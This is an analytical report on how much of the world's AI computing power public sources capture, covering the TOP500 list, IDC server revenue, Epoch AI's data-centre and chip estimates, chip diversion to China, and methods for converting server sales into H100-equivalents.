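The difference is just as large for individual chips. On HPL, one of LineShine's processors performs about 48 trillion operations per second, slightly more than the 42 trillion of one of JUPITER's Nvidia chips. On HPL-MxP, LineShine's processor reaches 175 trillion and JUPITER's chip 337 trillion. These results give export-control officials valuable information about a Chinese-designed chip that sales figures could not provide. But a newspaper reader who learned only that China had the world's fastest supercomputer would get the wrong idea about AI. In World Trade Scanner's *China’s LineShine Supercomputer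 Overtakes U.S. Rival, Signalling New Phase in Technology Race*, an expert named Goodrich called LineShine impressive but said it could not compare with the machines American AI laboratories have built.

Ranking machines by HPL-MxP would not solve the problem, because this test is also voluntary and even fewer large machines seem to have a result. At JUPITER's speed per chip, Eagle would score about 4.8 exaflop/s and rank sixth, but it is not in the top ten, so Microsoft has probably never submitted a result. The test is also a linear-algebra problem, and a high score does not guarantee that a machine will train or run a language model equally well.

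### How much of the world's AI compute is on the list?

The June 2026 data make it possible to estimate the share, although they do not state how many accelerators each machine has. They give a number of "cores", which includes both the cores of the ordinary processors and the larger computing units inside the accelerators. The number of accelerators follows from the design of the server:

accelerators = total cores ÷ cores per server × accelerators per server

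Each of Eagle's servers has two 48-core processors and eight H100s with 132 units each, which makes 1,152 cores, counting each H100 unit as a core. Eagle has 2,073,600 cores, so it has 1,800 servers and 14,400 H100s.

The next step is to convert other chips into H100-equivalents. The weights here compare peak speeds at 16 bits, rounded. Nvidia's H200 and GH200 and AMD's MI300A count as 1, Nvidia's B200 as 2.3, AMD's MI355X as 2.5 and its MI300X as 1.3. Older or slower chips count for less: 0.84 for Intel's GPU Max, 0.39 for AMD's MI250X, 0.32 for Nvidia's A100 and 0.13 for its V100. Two of the top ten, LineShine and Fugaku, have no accelerators and count as zero. The other eight come to about 181,000 H100-equivalents:

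| Machine | Accelerators | Weight | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 63,744 | 0.84 | 53,500 |
| El Capitan | 45,000 | 1 | 45,000 |
| JUPITER Booster | 23,536 | 1 | 23,500 |
| Frontier | 38,416 | 0.39 | 15,000 |
| Eagle | 14,400 | 1 | 14,400 |
| HPC7 | 13,736 | 1 | 13,700 |
| Alps | 10,400 | 1 | 10,400 |
| HPC6 | 13,320 | 0.39 | 5,200 |

The same method gives about 158,000 H100-equivalents for TOP500 ranks 11 to 100, 27,000 for ranks 101 to 200 and 10,000 for ranks 201 to 300. The last 200 machines are small and might add another 6,000, though this is a guess. Even if each had enough H100s to match the machine at rank 300, they would add only about 26,000. The whole list therefore has roughly 380,000 H100-equivalents.

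That is 1.9% of the roughly 20 million that Epoch AI counts as sold by the end of 2025. June 2026 is a fairer date for the comparison. If sales grew at the rate Epoch AI estimates, the total by then was about 30 million and the share was about 1.3%.

Several of these assumptions are rough. Epoch AI compares chips at 8 bits rather than 16. Doing the same here would lower the list's total by a few per cent, mainly because the MI250X is no faster at 8 bits. The core counts cover only the part of a machine that ran the test. Peak speeds can also be misleading, since Aurora ranks above El Capitan in the table but was slower on HPL-MxP. Leaving out LineShine is debatable, because it matched JUPITER on HPL-MxP and could reasonably count as another 23,500 H100-equivalents.

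None of this would change the answer much. If the true figure for the list were 50% higher, and the world total were only the 16 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks were running at the end of 2025, the list's share would still be under 4%. A single building at Stargate Abilene has a third as much AI compute as the whole June list. In September 2026, Epoch AI counted two more of these buildings as operational, and neither is on the November list.

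The organisers could fairly reply that they never set out to count every large computer. By their own account, the TOP500 began as a one-time exercise for a small conference in Mannheim. They compiled a second list later that year, found the comparison useful and carried on. They also have no way to make an owner run HPL.

The TOP500's organizers present it as a list of "the world's most powerful supercomputers", and news agencies repeat this. In November, Xinhua called LineShine the world's most powerful supercomputer without adding that the ranking covers only machines whose owners took part. It would be more accurate to describe the list as the 500 machines with the fastest accepted results in 64-bit linear algebra.

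Supercomputer rankings may include nearly all the machines used for publicly funded science outside China, because national laboratories have little reason to hide their machines and often want the publicity. Governments can learn a lot from the rankings about whether their universities are falling behind those of other countries. They could also use them to see how far public research as a whole has fallen behind private AI companies, if they get the companies' figures elsewhere.

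## How much cloud, private and diverted capacity is missing?

Surveys of the HPC market include many machines whose owners would never submit a test result to the TOP500, but they still miss most of the server market. According to Joseph and colleagues, buyers spent just under $30 billion in 2025 on HPC and AI servers for their own sites. Seminara and Fernandez put the whole server market at $444.1 billion that year:

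$30 billion ÷ $444.1 billion ≈ 6.8%

The on-premises servers Hyperion counted therefore come to roughly 7% of IDC's market total. The ratio is approximate because the two firms may define a server differently and some of Hyperion's $30 billion could fall outside IDC's total. The $30 billion is almost certainly for 2025. Hyperion's slide dates it to 2026, but the heading is about 2025 and the presentation is from May 2026. Even if all the servers Hyperion counted were AI servers, they would equal only about 9% of the $318 billion that IDC counted for AI infrastructure.

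On-premises HPC servers' share of the server market is also shrinking. Hyperion's figure for these servers grew by 15.0% in 2025, while IDC's figure for the whole market grew by 80.4%, which implies that the share was about 10.6% in 2024. Forecasts of the whole market based on HPC servers would have missed most of its growth.

Hyperion also estimates how much HPC users spend on cloud computing, and expects this to reach nearly $30 billion by 2030. But OpenAI and Anthropic alone reportedly spent $23.1 billion on cloud compute in 2025, according to figures Epoch AI uses in its models. So Hyperion's estimate is very unlikely to include much of the compute that AI developers rent.

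### Servers with no named buyer

IDC's server tracker covers the cloud companies that HPC surveys miss, but the public figures give little detail about them. Stolarski and colleagues attributed $89.7 billion of server revenue in the second quarter of 2026, or 53.9% of the total, to ODM Direct. An ODM, or original design manufacturer, designs and builds hardware for other companies. A hyperscaler that wants tens of thousands of identical servers can order them from an ODM instead of buying brand-name servers from Dell or Lenovo.

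IDC includes this $89.7 billion in its world total, but the public table does not divide it by manufacturer, buyer or site. Elsewhere, the table names five vendors, which together took 30.5% of revenue, but none of their customers.

It is unclear how much of the $89.7 billion in ODM revenue came from AI servers. Servers without accelerators brought in about $51.4 billion across the whole market, so ODM revenue from accelerated servers could be anywhere from about $38 billion, if ODMs sold all of the servers without accelerators, to the full $89.7 billion, if they sold none.

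ODM Direct is also an imperfect proxy for hyperscalers. Its share of revenue fell from 60.6% to 53.9% in a year, as brand-name vendors grew faster. IDC's analysts see demand spreading to neoclouds, government-backed projects and ordinary companies. But the ODM share would also fall if a hyperscaler moved a large order to Dell, and a reader of the public table could not tell which had happened.

### Accelerators in the wrong category

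IDC classifies servers as non-accelerated, GPU or "other accelerated". If a user adds accelerators to a non-accelerated server after purchase, IDC's tracker still counts it as non-accelerated and presumably omits the price of the chips, which an estimate based on chip sales would include. IDC does not publish how often this happens, but it is probably rare in the largest clusters, where manufacturers deliver chips, boards and cooling as one system.

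The GPU class can err in the other direction, since some companies use GPUs to render images rather than to run AI.

The "other accelerated" class causes a bigger problem. It combines two kinds of chip:

- Application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs) have a fixed, purpose-built design. They include custom AI chips such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium.
- Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) are chips that a customer can configure after manufacture. They have many uses outside AI.

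Revenue from this class grew by 237.6% in a year, from about $8.1 billion to $27.5 billion. Custom AI chips probably account for most of the increase. Even if all of the $8.1 billion had come from FPGAs and their sales had stayed the same, ASIC servers would have brought in more than $19 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

A monitor who excluded the "other" class of accelerated servers because it includes FPGAs would greatly understate the growth of AI servers. Revenue from GPU servers grew by 28.1%, while revenue from both accelerated classes together grew by about 50%. The "other" class's share of accelerated revenue rose from 11% in the second quarter of 2025 to 24% a year later.

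### Coverage of the open databases

Epoch AI estimates that its older list of GPU clusters covered 10–20% of the world's AI computing power in early 2025. It estimates that its newer database of AI data centres covered 46% on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

Nobody has counted all the world's AI chips, so these percentages depend on another estimate:

coverage = compute at the listed sites ÷ estimated compute worldwide

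The worldwide estimate comes from Epoch AI's chip sales data. Suppose, for illustration, that the listed sites have 15 million H100-equivalents. Coverage of 46% would then imply a world total of about 33 million, and the ends of the coverage interval would imply 50 million and 19 million. The compute at the listed sites is also uncertain.

A monitor cannot use the coverage figure to improve the estimate of the world total, because dividing the compute at the listed sites by 46% just gives back the estimate from chip sales. If that estimate is too low, the database will seem more complete than it is.

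According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, estimated coverage was 44% in September 2026, when the database had 86 sites. The rise of two percentage points since then is far smaller than the interval, but it may still be real, since the same errors probably affect both estimates.

Some of the missing capacity is in data centres of less than 100 megawatts, which attract less news coverage and are harder to find. Epoch AI thinks they add up to a significant amount of compute. It also deliberately leaves out most data centres that opened before 2024, so AI chips in older buildings are mostly missing.

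Epoch AI broke down the older list's coverage by chip and company. The list included 20–37% of Nvidia's H100s, 18% of AMD's MI300Xs and 12% of Nvidia's older A100s, but only about 2% of the chips Nvidia designed for sale in China. It included 43% of Meta's capacity, 20% of Microsoft's and 10% of Amazon's. If Meta and Amazon had owned the same amount of compute, the list would have shown Meta with more than four times as much.

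*Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that the list covered only about 10% of the total performance of all AI chips produced up to 2025, but finds that it included about half of the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs. The list could therefore be more useful to a regulator interested in the largest training runs than to someone estimating the world total.

The table compares these figures with the EU's register of data centres. IDC's press releases give no estimate of the server tracker's coverage.

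| Source | Compared with | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Joseph and colleagues (Hyperion), on-premises servers, 2025 | IDC's server revenue | About 7% |
| Epoch AI, GPU clusters, early 2025 | World AI computing power | 10–20% |
| EU data-centre register, first reports | Eligible sites | About 36% |
| Epoch AI, AI data centres, December 2026 | World AI computing power | 46% (30–79%) |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because they measure shares of money, computing power and sites.

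### Private owners

Epoch AI attributes about 71% of AI compute to five hyperscalers, but the rest is harder to trace. Dozens of neoclouds and other companies own roughly a quarter of the computing power in Nvidia chips, and Epoch AI knows of no full breakdown of that share.

Nvidia earned 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025 from "sovereign AI", its term for projects that build up a country's own AI capacity. Governments usually promote these projects, but companies own many of them, so the same chips may count as both sovereign and neocloud capacity. Some private owners are not AI companies in the usual sense. Tesla, for example, said it had 120,000 H100-equivalents for training in September 2025.

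How much outsiders know about an owner depends partly on whether it is publicly traded. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, is publicly traded. It disclosed that it had 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of power capacity at the end of 2024, and it reported its power capacity every quarter in 2025. From these figures, Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave had 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a narrow 90% interval of 811,000 to 866,000. A private company of the same size would not have to publish such figures.

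Even a good list of owners leaves out chips that nobody has bought yet. Nvidia held inventory worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI does not include in its main ownership figures.

### Developers that use other companies' chips

Knowing who owns a chip and where it is may not reveal who uses it. At the end of 2025, Amazon's campus in Indiana had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100-equivalents. Amazon owned them, but Anthropic was probably the only user or by far the largest one, according to Epoch AI. An ownership database lists these chips under Amazon and a map places them in Indiana, but neither includes Anthropic.

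Epoch AI has estimated how much compute five leading developers used at the end of 2025. The last column names the main owners of the chips:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
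| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 2.9 million H100-equivalents, or 18% of the 16 million that Epoch AI estimates were running worldwide. A list of owners would show almost none of that capacity under their names.

Together, the five developers used about 6.1 million, or 38% of the total. The other 62% includes Google's and Meta's advertising systems, the cloud customers of all the hyperscalers, and many smaller users. No public source breaks this share down by user. A regulator looking for an unknown developer with a large training run would have to search this share, where the public data are weakest.

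Renting can also make a monitor count the same chips several times. Microsoft rents some compute from neoclouds and then rents it to its own customers, according to Epoch AI. If a neocloud, Microsoft and an AI developer each reported the capacity available to them, all three could include the same cluster. Adding up the reports would then count that cluster three times, even if each report were accurate.

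It is also difficult to decide what counts as a developer's own use. Microsoft has run OpenAI's models for its cloud customers on compute equal to as much as 25% of OpenAI's fleet. Epoch AI leaves this compute out of OpenAI's figure, but it includes the compute that cloud companies use to serve Anthropic's models, roughly 10% of Anthropic's total, because Anthropic pays for it. This treatment follows each company's accounting but makes the two figures slightly harder to compare. Counting all the Microsoft compute as OpenAI's would raise the estimate for OpenAI from 1.74 million to about 2.2 million H100-equivalents.

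### Chinese companies that rent chips abroad

Chinese developers can also rent compute outside China, which US rules generally allow. Epoch AI names ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, as one of Oracle's AI cloud customers. Epoch AI's figures for China cover only chips that Chinese companies own, so they exclude the compute ByteDance rents from Oracle.

In June 2025, Malaysia's government was looking into a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had travelled there to build AI models on Nvidia chips in local data centres and planned to take the finished models back to China (Fortune, 2025). In November 2026, a CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced Nvidia chips to companies in Southeast Asia (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns*, 2026).

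The research institute Pacific Forum uses the term "black compute network" for overseas data centres and supply chains that give Chinese organisations access to restricted chips. The term is too broad for monitoring because it combines chip rental that may be legal with illegal exports. Export-control officers need to distinguish the two, as does anyone estimating China's installed base, since only the exported chips are in China.

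None of these sources gives a total for the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. This gap does not affect the world total, which already includes those chips under their owners. But China's share of ownership understates how much compute Chinese developers can use.

### Why sales data stop at the first buyer

Nvidia records its sale to the first buyer, often a server maker, which then records its own sale to the next company. Neither has to report whether that company later leases or resells the machine. Market trackers have good reason to ignore resales, because counting the same server at every sale would overstate the size of the market.

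Nvidia reports the share of its revenue that comes from its largest cloud customers, which probably includes what they buy through server makers, but it does not publish a similar breakdown for small customers. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia attributes sales to its largest customers correctly, and that most diverted chips pass through server makers or smaller cloud companies in Asia.

Diverted chips are chips that reach a country in violation of export controls. The original seller has already recorded them as sold, so they are usually in the world total but listed under the wrong owner or country. Adding an estimate of diverted chips to worldwide sales would count them twice.

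### How many chips have reached China illegally?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about 3% of the world's AI compute and roughly a third of China's. At the upper end, more than half of China's AI compute would have arrived illegally.

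The researchers made two estimates and combined them. For the first, they collected allegations from indictments and news investigations, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They then allowed for false or exaggerated allegations and for cases that nobody had discovered. A simplified version of the calculation is:

diverted compute = alleged compute × share that reached China ÷ share of diversion detected

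If half of the alleged compute reached China and investigators detected a quarter of all diversion, the total would be 564,000 H100-equivalents, close to Epoch AI's middle estimate of 530,000 for this method. The total would be 1.4 million if investigators detected 10% of diversion, and 176,000 if they detected 80%.

Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the detection rate, for which there is almost no direct evidence. Epoch AI's middle value of about 25% is partly based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. These comparisons may be reasonable, but nobody can check whether chip diversion is equally hard to detect.

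Two cases account for about 90% of the compute allegedly diverted to China. One concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to reporting cited by Epoch AI, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 does not prove that the chips went to China, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none did.

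The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by an estimate of the chips each one sold. This gives a middle estimate of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The two methods agree fairly well, but their intervals are so wide that this is only weak confirmation. Some of the reports behind them may also describe the same chips.

Other researchers have reached broadly similar results. The think tank CNAS publicised a working paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist in CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025). They estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips had reached China illegally in 2024. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended their work to 2025. Epoch AI converted the estimates into H100-equivalents, with 90% intervals in brackets:

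| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The three estimates are not independent, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI based much of its second method on the CNAS model. Epoch AI's totals are higher partly because it assumes that more of the chips were newer, faster models.

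China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with large-scale diversion, but countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different rules for goods that pass through a third country. The figures also don't show which chips the servers contain.

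Researchers who count only documented chips find far fewer. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutions had obtained at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. These sums are less than 1% of the $2.5 billion in the largest American case. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the total, because it counted only chips that official documents and trade records mentioned explicitly.

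### What the prosecutions add

Prosecutors can demand invoices, messages and shipping records that researchers cannot see, so their cases provide some of the best evidence on individual shipments. But an indictment is an allegation, and the quantities in it can be ambiguous.

In the largest case, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. They alleged in the indictment that most of the servers went to China, but the only amount they explicitly said arrived there was $510 million worth, in April and May 2025. Epoch AI converts the full $2.5 billion into about 141,000 H100-equivalents. At the same ratio, $510 million would be about 29,000, so estimates based on the indictment can differ by a factor of about five, depending on which amount a researcher uses.

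Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026 over 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. The accused included Supermicro employees and a senior Nvidia manager, whom prosecutors called the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). It was the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over alleged illegal exports. With the usual eight chips per server, the 130 servers would hold about 1,000 chips, or roughly 2,600 H100-equivalents. This is less than 0.5% of Epoch AI's estimate for all diversion up to the end of 2025.

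In October 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company and accused him of helping to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers with restricted Nvidia components to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

A few cases have gone beyond accusations. Epoch AI lists 1,776 H100s in a case against the company Hao Global, and a plea deal supports the claim that the chips reached China.

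Monitors have to be careful when adding such cases to a running total. Prosecutors may announce a case a year or more after the shipments, so a rise in indictments in 2026 would not show that diversion rose that year. Charges can also reflect enforcement effort. If officials doubled the number of investigators, cases could increase even while diversion fell.

### What is still unknown about China

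Diverted chips could substantially raise China's share of the world's AI compute. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding diverted chips, and between about 7% and 13% if Epoch AI's range for diversion is added. The estimate from customs records, about 10% of all AI compute since 2022, falls within this range.

Chips made in China add more uncertainty. According to Epoch AI, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the country's leading source of new AI compute by early 2026, at least on paper. Estimates of Huawei's output are much less certain than those of Nvidia's sales, so outsiders will know less about China's total as Huawei's share grows, unless the company discloses more.

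Lists of Chinese machines are also incomplete. Using IDC's national total, Epoch AI estimated that its older cluster list covered 10–20% of China's AI computing power between the end of 2020 and the end of 2024. The list's global coverage was about the same, which is surprising because it included only 2% of Nvidia's chips for the Chinese market. The 10–20% and 2% figures could both be right if the list mostly included older or Chinese-made chips, but IDC's total could also be too low.

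Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch AI's data to compare countries and treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds. They left China out of a chart of planned clusters because there was too little information. This approach is sensible because computers missing from the data may still exist.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its compute without better information about customers. Even an accurate count of the chips in China would leave out the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad and would not show who uses those chips.

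Satellite images have recently revealed some of the missing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a larger site in the same region, with 123,000 H100-equivalents and 221 megawatts of IT power. ByteDance "possibly" owns the chips there and may also use them.

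The estimate for the larger site assumes that it uses Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Epoch AI assumes that an Nvidia GB200 needs 2,090 watts of IT power and equals 2.53 H100s, so 221 megawatts could instead run about 106,000 GB200s, or 268,000 H100-equivalents. The buildings and cooling equipment could look much the same from above with either chip, so an analyst who was wrong about the chips could be wrong about the site's computing power by a factor of about two.

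## Can server revenue be converted into computing power?

IDC measures servers in dollars, while a monitor of AI compute wants operations per second. The conversion is simple to write down:

computing power = (revenue ÷ average selling price) × accelerators per server × operations per second per accelerator

Revenue and the average selling price come from IDC. The average selling price is revenue divided by units sold, so the division in brackets gives the number of servers, which IDC leaves out of its free releases. IDC doesn't publish the average number of accelerators per server, so an analyst has to work it out from the servers' design. The last factor comes from the chip makers' specification sheets, but it also depends on which chips the servers contained. For example, at 8-bit precision, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips is about 17 times as fast as an H20.

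### The second quarter of 2026

Stolarski and colleagues put revenue from GPU servers at $87.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and their average price at nearly $170,200:

$87,400,000,000 ÷ $170,200 ≈ 514,000 servers

The same division for servers without accelerators gives about 4 million, which brings the total for the two classes to 4.5 million. Another firm's figures imply a similar total. Lee and Li (2026), in *Arm-based servers take the lead in 4Q26 growth*, report a forecast of 4.89 million servers for the fourth quarter, 5.5% more than in the third, which implies about 4.6 million for the third quarter. However, almost nine in ten of these servers have no GPU, so the agreement is weak evidence for the estimate of the GPU class.

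A traditional AI server has eight GPUs. Nvidia sells most of its Blackwell chips in a rack called the NVL72, which holds 72 GPUs in 18 trays of four. IDC's figures imply about 2.1 million chips if each server has four accelerators, and about 4.1 million if each has eight.

Confusing dies with GPUs can easily introduce another factor-of-two error, because each Blackwell GPU consists of two dies. Nvidia's chief executive gave the company's 3 million Blackwell GPUs as 6 million because he was counting dies, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

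### Does IDC count a tray or a whole rack?

Public information does not show whether IDC counts each tray of an NVL72 as a server or the whole rack as one. Four accelerators per server is about right for Blackwell if it counts trays, but the number is 72 if it counts racks.

According to Seminara and Fernandez (2026), a typical server has one or more processors, a motherboard, memory, storage, power supplies and network interfaces. An NVL72 tray has most of these, but its power supplies are in the rack. A government could probably find out whether IDC counts a tray as a server by asking IDC or by reading the unit recognition section of its taxonomy (IDC, 2024), which costs $7,500.

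Prices suggest that IDC counts each tray as a server. Estimates for an NVL72 range from $2.6 million for the first version to $4 million for the second, or $144,000 to $222,000 per tray. IDC's average of $170,200 falls within that range.

But a mix of different machines can also produce this average. Suppose IDC counts each rack as one server, and buyers received 24,000 racks at $3 million each and 490,000 small GPU servers at about $31,000 each. The average price would again be about $170,000, but the racks would contain 1.7 million leading AI chips, compared with 2.1 million if every server were a four-chip tray.

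The price makes eight accelerators per server unlikely, because it would leave only $21,300 for each accelerator and its share of the server. Epoch AI estimates that a Blackwell chip alone costs at least $33,000, and even an H100 cost $22,000 to $30,000 in 2025. The estimate of 4.1 million chips is therefore better treated as an upper bound.

### From chips to H100-equivalents

The next step requires an assumption about the mix of chips. Blackwell chips made up almost all of Nvidia's AI chip sales by late 2025, and Epoch AI reports that Nvidia had recognised no sales of Rubin, the next generation, by the time its fiscal quarter ended in July 2026. One plausible mix is therefore all Blackwell, at 2.53 H100-equivalents per chip.

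The other mix allows for older and weaker chips by assuming that the GPU servers of 2026 contained the same chips that Nvidia sold a year earlier. Epoch AI estimates that 63% of the chips sold in the second quarter of 2025 were Blackwells, 22% were H100s or H200s, and 15% were H20s. On average, each chip was equivalent to 1.84 H100s.

The last column multiplies the result by the H100's peak speed, which Epoch AI gives as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

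| Accelerators per server | Chip mix | H100-equivalents | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Same as a year earlier | 3.8 million | 7.5 × 10²¹ |
| 4 | All Blackwell | 5.2 million | 1.0 × 10²² |
| 8 | Same as a year earlier | 7.6 million | 1.5 × 10²² |
| 8 | All Blackwell | 10.4 million | 2.1 × 10²² |

The highest of the four estimates is 2.8 times the lowest. All four assume that IDC's revenue and price figures are exact and that every GPU server is an AI server with leading chips.

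### Comparison with a chip count

Epoch AI's sales estimates for 2026 are still incomplete, so the second quarter of 2025 is a better test. IDC's growth rates imply that GPU servers brought in about $68.2 billion that quarter. At the average price of $118,600, that revenue would buy about 575,000 servers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 1.03 million AI chips in the same quarter and AMD sold 77,000.

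This is only about 1.9 leading chips per GPU server. Assuming four per server would have given 2.3 million chips, more than twice the independent count, and assuming eight would have given more than four times that count. Errors in the chip count cannot explain the gap, because the total would be only 1.34 million even if the true number for every chip model were at the top of Epoch AI's 90% interval. Allowing three months for chips to reach the server makers raises the ratio only slightly, to about 2.3.

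The most likely explanation is that IDC's GPU class contains many small machines. A server with one modest graphics card counts as a GPU server, while Epoch AI leaves out lower-grade data-centre chips such as Nvidia's L40. The money is consistent with this:

1. At Epoch AI's prices, the 1.11 million leading chips cost about $34 billion.
2. An eight-GPU H100 server sold for about 38% more than its GPUs, and Epoch AI thinks the premium for an NVL72 is broadly similar. Servers containing all the leading chips would therefore have cost about $47 billion.
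3. This leaves about $21 billion of IDC's GPU-server revenue for other machines.

If IDC counts trays, the leading chips filled about 220,000 servers, and the other 355,000 cost about $60,000 each. If it counts racks, the leading chips filled about 66,000 servers, and the other 509,000 cost about $42,000 each. Both prices are believable for a server with a few lesser GPUs, so we can't tell from this comparison either which way IDC counts.

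The comparison for 2026 is rougher. Nvidia's and AMD's chips in the second quarter of 2025 came to about 2.0 million H100-equivalents. If GPU sales grew at the 2.5-fold yearly rate that Epoch AI estimates for the whole market, they reached about 5 million in the second quarter of 2026, close to the 5.2 million in the table.

That agreement is probably luck, because the same assumption of four chips per server gave double the correct figure a year earlier. The assumption also implies an impossibly high chip cost. Five million H100-equivalents would be about 2 million Blackwells, which would cost $85 billion at $43,000 each (Epoch AI's price for the newer B300). That would have left server makers about $2 billion for everything else in the machines.

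The delay between chip sales and server sales may explain much of the conflict. If the servers IDC counted contained chips sold in the previous quarter, the estimate falls to about 4 million H100-equivalents, or 1.6 million Blackwells costing $68 billion. With the usual premium, the servers would have cost about $93 billion. That is close to IDC's $87.4 billion but leaves no revenue for the small machines. GPU sales may also have grown less than 2.5-fold.

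### Why revenue rose while units fell

GPU-server revenue rose by 28.1% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, but the number of GPU servers fell by 10.8%. The average price rose by 43.6%, which more than made up for it:

0.892 × 1.436 ≈ 1.281

Neither server revenue nor the number of units measures computing power. A reader might conclude from revenue alone that the world was adding AI compute 28% faster than a year before, or from units alone that it was adding less.

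Suppose a company bought 100 eight-GPU H100 servers one year and 89 four-GPU Blackwell trays the next. It would have bought 11% fewer servers and less than half as many chips, but its purchases would have grown from 800 to about 900 H100-equivalents, because each Blackwell GPU has about two and a half times the computing power of an H100.

Google's TPUs show the same effect in real sales. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Broadcom shipped about 485,000 TPUs in the second quarter of 2026, 30% fewer than the 691,000 shipped a year earlier. But the total computing power of those shipments rose by about 60%, from 0.63 million to roughly 1 million H100-equivalents.

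The number of GPU servers in IDC's data fell by 10.8%, but their total computing power could still have grown because of the change in chip mix alone. If the number of accelerators per server stayed the same and the mix shifted from that of mid-2025 to all Blackwell, computing power would have risen by about 38% per server and 23% in total.

### Dearer memory or more powerful machines?

The higher price could mean that buyers got better machines or paid more for the same ones. According to Stolarski and colleagues, server makers mostly blame the cost of memory and flash storage, along with suppliers rationing scarce components.

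Servers without accelerators provide a rough control, because they also need memory but contain no AI chips. Their average price rose by 33.5%, from about $9,800 to nearly $13,000. How much of the 43.6% this explains depends on how it carries over to GPU servers:

| Assumption about dearer components | Effect on GPU-server price | Increase left to explain |
|---|---|---|
| They added the same $3,200 to every server | 3% | 40% |
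| They raised the cost of everything except the GPUs by 33.5% | 9% | 31% |
| They raised the price of the whole server by 33.5% | 33.5% | 8% |

The first assumption is too low, since a GPU server has far more memory than an ordinary one. The last is probably too high, because GPUs make up most of the cost of an AI server. The middle row uses the 38% server premium, which implies that parts other than GPUs account for about 28% of the price. It leaves out any increase in the price of the high-bandwidth memory inside the GPUs, so the true effect of memory could be larger.

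The control is also imperfect, because companies may have bought ordinary servers with better processors or more memory in 2026. If they did, the 33.5% figure overstates how much component prices rose.

Besides computing power, the remainder includes any change in Nvidia's profit margin and in the proportion of small GPU servers. If buyers of cheap machines with a single graphics card dropped out because memory was too expensive, the average server price would rise and unit sales would fall, even if AI chip sales stayed the same. IDC's public figures cannot separate this effect from a shift to faster chips.

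### Counting the same chip twice

A chip's price appears in the chip maker's revenue and again in the server maker's. In May 2023, the eight GPUs in an H100 server cost about $195,000 and the whole server about $270,000, according to estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis that Epoch AI cites. Adding the two sales gives about $465,000, 72% more than the server's price.

The same mistake is possible with custom chips. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, had $16.7 billion of AI chip revenue in its fiscal third quarter of 2026, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. IDC counted $27.5 billion of revenue from servers with non-GPU accelerators in an overlapping quarter. Adding the two figures to get $44.2 billion would probably count many TPUs twice. The growth rates can still be compared and are similar, at 221% for Broadcom and 237.6% for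 IDC's category.

Nvidia's own accounts contain a smaller overlap. The company sells chips to cloud providers, rents some of them back, and sells cloud services that run on them. Both the chip sale and the cloud service count as Compute revenue, which is one reason Epoch AI subtracts a small share before estimating the number of chips. Nvidia also sells some complete servers, so part of its revenue comes from other components and should be excluded from the estimate.

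A monitor can avoid most double counting by choosing one point in the supply chain and using only sales at that point.

### Chips without a market price

The formula is hardest to use for custom chips. IDC's release gives no average price for the "other accelerated" class, so a reader cannot even work out the number of servers. It also does not include IDC's method for valuing a server whose main component the buyer designed.

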